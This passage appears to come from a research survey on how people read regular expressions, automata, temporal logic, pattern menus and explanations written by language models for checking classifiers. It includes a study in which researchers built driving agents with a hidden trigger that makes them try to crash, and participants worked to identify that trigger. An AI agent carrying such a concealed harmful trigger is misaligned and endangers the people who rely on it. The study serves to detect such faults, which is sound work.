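An error here is probably a page with at least one wrong answer, because getting 64% of individual answers wrong would be worse than guessing. Each notation appeared on 117 pages, so people made a mistake on 51% of the pages with conventional expressions and 32% with procedural diagrams. If mistakes were independent, about 87% of individual answers were right with conventional expressions and 92% with procedural diagrams.

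People read the two kinds of diagram significantly faster than the two kinds of text. Blackwell reports no separate significance test for errors, but a gap of 60 to 38 is unlikely to be chance. The results for the first page are much less certain, since only about ten people started with each notation. The declarative diagram lost its early advantage in accuracy, while the procedural diagram had the lowest error rate at the start and at the end. The procedural diagram's main drawback is that it takes up far more space than an expression.

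Conventional regular expressions may be difficult for people partly because they contain little redundancy. Blackwell cites Thomas Green's observation that a small random change to an expression usually produces another valid expression instead of an obvious mistake. For example, (b|c|ab)\* describes the a-then-b classifier, but adding one bar gives (b|c|a|b)\*, which accepts every trace.

*An Empirical Study on the Readability of Regular Expressions* (Hollmann and Hanenberg, 2017) also compared textual with graphical expressions. There seems to be no experiment on how readers' accuracy changes as the diagram of an automaton grows, so limits such as DISC's ten states rest on researchers' judgement of what people can read. Blackwell's diagrams showed short expressions for things like prices and postcodes. DISC's malware automata have far more arrows, and it is unknown whether diagrams still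 have an advantage at that size.

### The same language written differently

Conventional expressions that describe the same language can also differ in difficulty. Chapman, Wang and Stolee, in *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, recruited 180 people online who had correctly answered at least four of five basic questions about regular expressions. Most had programmed before. Each person saw ten expressions and, for each one, judged whether it matched five given strings and then composed a string that it would match. About 30 people saw each expression.

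The table shows six of the 41 pairs that Chapman and colleagues reported. A question mark makes the part before it optional, and square brackets match any one of the characters inside them. A backslash makes a special character stand for itself. Each cell gives the score for the first form, then the second.

| First form | Second form | Judging strings | Composing a match | Significant difference |
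|---|---|---|---|---|
| deedo(do)? | deedo\|deedodo | 77%, 90% | 60%, 63% | judging |
| :\|; | numeric codes for : and ; | 94%, 66% | 47%, 23% | judging |
| [}{] | \\{\|\\} | 79%, 70% | 50%, 87% | composing |
| tri[a-f]3 | tri(a\|b\|c\|d\|e\|f)3 | 94%, 86% | 83%, 80% | neither |
| RR\* | R+ | 86%, 92% | 67%, 67% | neither |
| zaa\* | za+ | 87%, 91% | 70%, 50% | neither |

Only seven of the 41 pairs differed significantly on either measure, and none differed on both. With 82 comparisons, about four would differ at the 5% level by chance. But five of the seven pairs involved characters written as numeric codes, which suggests that such codes really are harder to read. On one expression with these codes, people judged only 54% of strings correctly, barely better than guessing. A classifier's description that refers to system calls or sensor events by number would probably be hard to read for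 the same reason.

People judged *deedo|deedodo* more accurately than the shorter *deedo(do)?*, although programmers rarely spell out repetition as a choice. Of the 13,597 expressions from Python projects that Chapman and colleagues examined, 0.1% did so, while 14% used the question mark. Software that shortens an extracted expression may therefore make it harder to read.

People scored better on regular expressions whose smallest DFA had more states. Chapman and colleagues suggest that a larger DFA may accept fewer strings, which may make it easier to think of one that it accepts. The result does not mean that larger diagrams are easier to read, because the participants never saw the DFAs, which had only two to eight states.

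The expressions in this study were also search patterns, which match a string if they fit any part of it. For example, RR\* matches the word ARROW. A classifier's expression, however, has to fit the whole trace. A reader used to search patterns could see the b at the end of *a c b* and wrongly conclude that (b|c|ab)\* accepts this trace.

Cox, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *Learning and Using Formal Language*, found that choice is harder than repetition for beginners. They recruited 64 people at workplaces and public places in Toronto. Participants had to underline every part of a string that matched an expression. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on how much of the underlined text was correct and how much of the correct text was underlined. Participants averaged 0.82 on expressions with repetition, 0.72 on those with choice, and 0.68 on those with both.

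This doesn't contradict the result for *deedo|deedodo*, because Cox and colleagues compared expressions for different languages, while Chapman and colleagues compared two ways of writing the same language. The expression (b|c|ab)\* combines choice with repetition, so it belongs to the group beginners found hardest. Cox and colleagues, like Blackwell, replaced the star with the plus sign, so neither experiment tested whether people remember that a starred part can be absent.

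### Reading and writing

People who check a classifier read its description, and may also have to write a requirement for the software to test. In the studies of LTL, people made more mistakes writing formulas than describing them. Cox and colleagues found the same pattern for regular expressions in a pilot study with 36 students, who scored 0.78 on reading and 0.67 on writing. But the writing tasks needed longer expressions with more operators.

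In the main experiment, Cox and colleagues made the two tasks more alike and removed the time limits. The difference was then no longer significant, and people who did well on one task tended to do well on the other. Half the participants read expressions first and half wrote them first, with no measurable difference between the groups. Reading ten expressions without being told which answers were right did not noticeably help people write their own.

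In *Exploring Tools and Strategies Used During Regular Expression Composition Tasks*, Bai, Clee and colleagues gave 29 students an hour to write regular expressions for more realistic tasks, such as recognising a valid email address or finding a repeated word. Each task came with a description and several automatic tests, and the students could search the web and use any online tool. They passed all the tests in 28 of 94 attempts, or 30%. Twenty of the students had little or no experience with regular expressions, so professionals might do better.

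Students were more likely to pass all the tests if they tried to write a regular expression before searching for one. Those who used online tools that display expressions visually also passed more tests. The students chose their own methods, so it is unclear whether these methods helped or whether stronger students preferred them.

Even an expression that passed the tests could be wrong. For the email task, Bai and colleagues count .+@.+ as a possible solution because it passes, but it also accepts @@@, since a full stop stands for any character. If it were used as the requirement for an email classifier, it would therefore miss many faults.

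Professional programmers also say they find regular expressions difficult. In *Regexes are Hard*, Michael, Donohue and colleagues (2023) surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17. Of those asked, 88% said regular expressions were valuable in their job, but 70% disagreed that they are more readable than other code. Developers also reported testing an expression less thoroughly when only colleagues would use the results. The study did not measure how accurately developers read expressions.

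### Patterns and menus

Another approach keeps the temporal logic but hides it behind a limited set of phrases. Property specification patterns are a collection of common temporal properties, much like the Declare templates for business processes. The user picks a pattern and fills in the events, and software can supply the formula.

*On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compared these patterns with LTL and with an event processing language, in which people write queries that monitor a stream of events. In two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, each participant worked with one of the three notations. The patterns were the easiest to understand and LTL the hardest. The differences were statistically significant, and the second experiment reproduced them.

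The patterns also helped people write properties. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants formalised rules that a system must follow. Those who used patterns wrote the most correct versions overall, although more advanced users seemed to do about as well with the event processing language.

A pattern has a fixed formal meaning, unlike free English. *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance* describes structured languages that software can translate automatically into LTL and then check. However, these languages can express only what their patterns cover. None of the six templates tried earlier could express anything about the even-a classifier.

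*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) uses menus instead of phrases to help people understand an AI agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. The user chooses how a video clip should start and end, and what should happen in between. The software turns these choices into an LTLf formula and shows clips that satisfy it.

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people without specialist knowledge and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which they matched queries with English descriptions and with clips. About 90% of participants were right on four of the questions, and they did significantly better on all six than the 25% expected from guessing.

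These results are far better than those for STL, but the task was also easier, since people only had to recognise the right answer among four. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on what happens between the start and the end. That condition is the part of the query most like temporal logic, so the menus did not remove the difficulty entirely.

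In a second study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could find a fault. They built agents whose behaviour changed suddenly in a certain situation. One agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the trigger. Eight used the menus, and five watched clips that another program had selected as important.

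Four of the eight people who used the menus eventually named the exact trigger, compared with one of the other five. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Six of the eight revised their first guess after seeing more clips, and four of those six got closer to the right answer. With no description of the agent to read, they made guesses about it and asked for clips that could prove them wrong, much as L\* tests a DFA against counterexamples.

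### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now turn almost any formal description into fluent English. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help people predict what an agent will do. The study used a simulated rescue mission in which one agent clears rubble and another heals victims.

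Their software first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain an action, it gives a language model the series of tests in the tree that led to that action, and the language model writes a short explanation. Twenty-nine participants watched part of a mission and predicted the agent's next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The experiment compared these explanations with three other kinds and with no explanation. The odds in the table are the number of right predictions divided by the number of wrong ones.

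| Compared with | Odds of a right prediction with the tree-based explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 times as high | not asked |
| A language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's actions | 14.2 times as high | no significant difference |
| The same tests from the tree, put into words by a template | 18.1 times as high | the tree-based one |
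| An explanation by a human expert | no significant difference | the expert's |

The template gave people the same tests that the language model received, but it helped them much less than the language model's explanations did. The ratios suggest that people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation. A literal translation can therefore be accurate but leave out what readers need to know. The language model inferred what the agent was trying to do, which probably made the agent's next action easier to predict.

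A language model can also get this inference wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked explanations by GPT-4, a 2023 model, in situations where an agent that prioritizes exploring and one that prioritizes rescuing would take the same action. With only examples of the agent's actions, GPT-4 described the agent as rescuing, and it identified the exploring agent's strategy in none of 20 cases. With the tests from the tree, it identified the strategy in 18 cases, but the specific goal in only 7.

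Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they can still confuse evidence with expectation, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Kundu's experiment. This is a serious risk in checking a classifier. If the classifier has learned a strange rule, a language model may instead describe the sensible rule the classifier was supposed to learn.

Readers may not notice false information in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark it and found no significant link between what they marked and what was false. The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. However, the odds ratio was 1.6, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 10, so the experiment was too small to rule out that people notice many of them.

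How much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to how useful it was. They liked example-based explanations about as much as tree-based ones, although they predicted far less accurately with the example-based ones. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of a different agent.

People also write sentences that differ from their formulas. Amitai and colleagues describe one kind of query as finding clips in which the agent starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and drives behind another car throughout. Their formula is

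(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

The left side of an until formula need not hold at the moment the right side becomes true, so a clip in which the agent is no longer behind a car when it reaches lane 4 satisfies the formula but not the plain-language sentence.

An earlier design used a formula for "the frog crosses the river without turning back" that begins with "if the frog starts before the river". Any clip in which the frog starts somewhere else satisfies this formula, whether or not the frog crosses the river.

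Simple sentences can also be ambiguous. "Every a is followed by b" could describe the a-then-b classifier or the looser rule that allows other symbols in between. Researchers can test a sentence by asking people, or a second language model, to label a set of traces using only that sentence. Software then compares their labels with the automaton's. If the set includes *a c b*, the ambiguity will probably cause some labels to differ from the automaton's.

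### Gaps in the evidence

Tracing one input, stating a whole rule and spotting a fault are different skills, and experiments on most notations have tested only some of them. The next table includes the experiments on temporal logic.

| Notation | What people have done in experiments | No known test |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | judged strings, composed a match, wrote expressions | stating the whole rule, spotting a fault |
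| Diagrams of expressions | judged strings | stating the whole rule, spotting a fault |
| Automaton tables and diagrams | none | all three skills |
| LTL and LTLf | judged traces, described formulas, wrote formulas | spotting a fault in a classifier |
| STL | judged whether rules guarantee a win | describing a formula |
| Property patterns | interpreted properties, wrote properties | spotting a fault in a classifier |
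| Menus that produce LTLf | matched queries with text and clips, looked for an agent's fault | describing a query in their own words |
| Explanations by language models | predicted an agent's next action, looked for false statements | stating the whole rule |

The lack of evidence on how people read automata matters most for the methods in the earlier sections, because DISC and L\* both produce DFAs. Blackwell's procedural diagram is the closest substitute, but his participants only judged individual strings. Someone can follow the arrows correctly for five strings and still be unable to say what all the accepted strings have in common.

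There also seems to be no experiment in which people read an automaton, expression or formula that software had learned from data or extracted from a network. Participants in the driving study watched clips of trained agents but had no formal description to read. Most expressions in Blackwell's experiment had a familiar purpose, which can help a reader guess what a part is for, but learned descriptions can contain parts that are accidents of training and have no purpose.

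The coffee classifier would be a good test case because it has a small automaton, a regular expression, an ambiguous English version and an exact one. Researchers could give each version to a different group and ask whether the classifier accepts *H2, coffee*, what its rule is, and whether anything about the rule looks wrong. Answers to the third question would show which notation helps people notice the classifier's mistake on that trace.
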